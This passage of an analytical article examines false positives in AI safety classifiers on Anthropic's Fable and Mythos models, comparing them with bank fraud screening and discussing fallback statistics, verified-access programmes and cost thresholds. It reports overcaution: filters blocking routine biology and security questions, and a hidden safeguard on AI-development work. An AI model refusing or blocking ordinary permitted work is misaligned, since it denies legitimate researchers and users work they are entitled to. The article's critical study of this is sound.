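| Biologists | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Security engineers | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Everyone else | 97,000 | 1% | 970 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3.1% | 3,070 |

Biologists and security engineers account for 3% of sessions but 68% of fallbacks to a weaker model. The company could truthfully report that fewer than 5% of all sessions fall back, even though biologists lost access to the stronger model in nine out of ten of theirs.

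Anthropic has since reported large reductions. The August figure comes from its post on biology, the September figure from its *Made with Fable 5.1*, and the November figures from Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| 2026 | What fell | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| August | Biology fallbacks on Fable 5 | About 85% |
| September | Computer security interventions per session in Claude Code, a programming tool | About 60% |
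| November | Computer security blocks, Fable 5.2 compared with 5.1 | About 60% |
| November | Biology blocks, Fable 5.2 compared with 5.1 | About 40% |

If these reductions could be combined, blocks would have fallen to about 9% of their original level in biology (0.15 × 0.6) and 16% in computer security (0.4 × 0.4). These are rough estimates because the figures cover different products. The figures also don't show how common blocks were to begin with, so a 60% reduction could leave a security engineer with 20 blocks in every 100 sessions or with two.

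Anthropic describes the September reduction both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions, but the two can differ. Suppose the filter intervened 100 times, 80 of them on harmless requests. If interventions fell to 40 and the filter still caught the 20 dangerous requests, false positives would have fallen from 80 to 20, a 75% reduction. Part of the reduction also came from allowing users to look for software flaws. That may be a good policy, but it doesn't require the filter to get better at telling defenders from attackers.

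The reduction in biology mostly helped people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. Suppose there were 10,000 biology fallbacks before the change, 1,000 of them in professional research. If the 85% reduction came entirely from the other 9,000, researchers would still have 1,000 of the remaining 1,500, and their share would rise from 10% to 67%. A stricter threshold for fraud can also concentrate the remaining mistakes in one group.

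#### When an honest researcher does not count

The system card describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, an honest security engineer whom the filter blocks on purpose is not a false positive. A bank that deliberately flagged every foreign payment could, by the same definition, report that it had no false positives. Anthropic used the term more broadly in its post on biology, where it included legitimate users it had chosen to block.

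One test in the System Card comes closer to measuring a false positive rate. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from older models and used a language model to pick out sessions that were purely defensive, such as fixing a known flaw. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two of the company's other models. Defensive sessions are the right denominator for a false positive rate in this kind of work, but the language model that picked them out may misclassify the same ambiguous requests as the filter.

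### Complaints and verified access

Complaints began within days of the launch. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer went to the weaker model. SC Media, which covers computer security, quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, saying Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards.

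These reports show what kinds of mistakes occurred but not how often. Anthropic's own advice is stronger evidence of the burden on scientists. On a support page, the company did not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development, because the filter blocked a large fraction of questions about subjects such as virology and toxicology.

The stricter filters have also spread beyond Fable. In September, one of them interrupted van de Meer while he was using Opus 5.5, and Opus 4.8 took over. According to the notice he received, the safeguards could flag work unrelated to computer security. He went through the company's verification process the same day.

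Verifying users gives the company information that their requests do not contain, much as a hotel booking helps a bank interpret a foreign payment. In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. It now has separate programmes for computer security and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security teams and acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work".

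OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar arrangement for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers", and offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Like a borrower with a thin file, an independent researcher may be honest but have little evidence to prove it.

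Verified access can also come with conditions. Anthropic at first limited its most capable model for security and biology, Mythos 5.1, to a set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that customers using such models must normally let the company keep data for 30 days for safety monitoring, although some are exempt.

A company can also offer a narrower product instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to the model. Anthropic's product Claude Security scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. This helps a company protect its own software, but it does not help a researcher whose work does not fit the product.

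### How far the comparison with fraud goes

A bank can ask a cardholder whether she made a payment, but an AI company that asks a user why she wants to know about a toxin usually has no way to check her answer. It may also never learn what she did with the information. A flag can therefore be correct under the company's rules even though the user was honest.

Suppose ten of a million biology sessions come from people planning an attack, and the filter catches all ten but also flags 10% of the others. Only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. Nobody knows the real base rate, which makes it impossible to calculate the true share of correct flags.

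Anthropic drew the samples in the system card from security-related traffic, so they are not a full control group. For one test, it sampled sessions that its own probes had picked out, so sessions the probes missed could not appear. Experts could instead grade a random sample of all sessions without knowing which ones the filter had flagged.

Anthropic could also measure the false positive rate among users it has verified. It has good reason to believe that a vetted vaccine laboratory is honest. With the laboratory's permission, it could run the public filter on the laboratory's requests without blocking anything, and count how often the filter would have intervened. Repeating this for hospitals, universities and security firms would give a rate for each kind of work.

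Users have fewer ways to challenge a mistake than bank customers do. A British bank customer can take a complaint to an independent ombudsman, while an Anthropic user can send feedback or apply for verified access, and the company decides what to do with either. Users also need to know about a flag to challenge it, and Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard for some work on developing advanced AI models. After protests from AI researchers, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

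But the usual consequence of a flag is much milder than a frozen bank account. The user still gets an answer, often from a model that was the best she could use a few months earlier. Anthropic argues that without the broad filter it would have had to delay Fable for everyone by weeks or months. That is a good defence of a temporary filter, though it weakens the longer researchers have to wait for a better one.

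#### When one miss could be a catastrophe

Safety filters differ most from fraud screening in how much harm a missed case can do. A bank loses money to fraud every day and can use those losses to decide how strict its rules should be. It can loosen a rule for a month, count the extra fraud and change the rule back. An AI company cannot safely learn this way about biological weapons, because a single attack could kill a great many people.

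Suppose a needless fallback costs a researcher $10 and a biological attack would cost $10 billion. If every dangerous request the filter missed led to an attack, the cost formula used for card payments would justify flagging any request with more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous, which could include nearly every question about biology. If only one missed request in a million led to an attack, the expected loss from a miss would be $10,000, and the threshold would rise to 0.1%. No record of past attacks exists to help choose between these assumptions.

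This uncertainty is a good reason to accept many false positives on requests where an answer could give real help with a weapon, but not to block questions about mitochondria. In August, Anthropic removed about 85% of biology fallbacks and reported that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research that could serve beneficial or harmful purposes. By its own account, most of the earlier fallbacks had added little protection, although it needed several weeks to build a filter that could do without them.

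In computer security, a safety filter's false positives can make the attacks it is meant to prevent more likely. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in a test, about 150 more than Opus 5.5, which found 81.3% with its safeguards turned off. If the filter wrongly passes a defender to the older Opus 4.8, she might miss even more flaws, and an attacker could find them.
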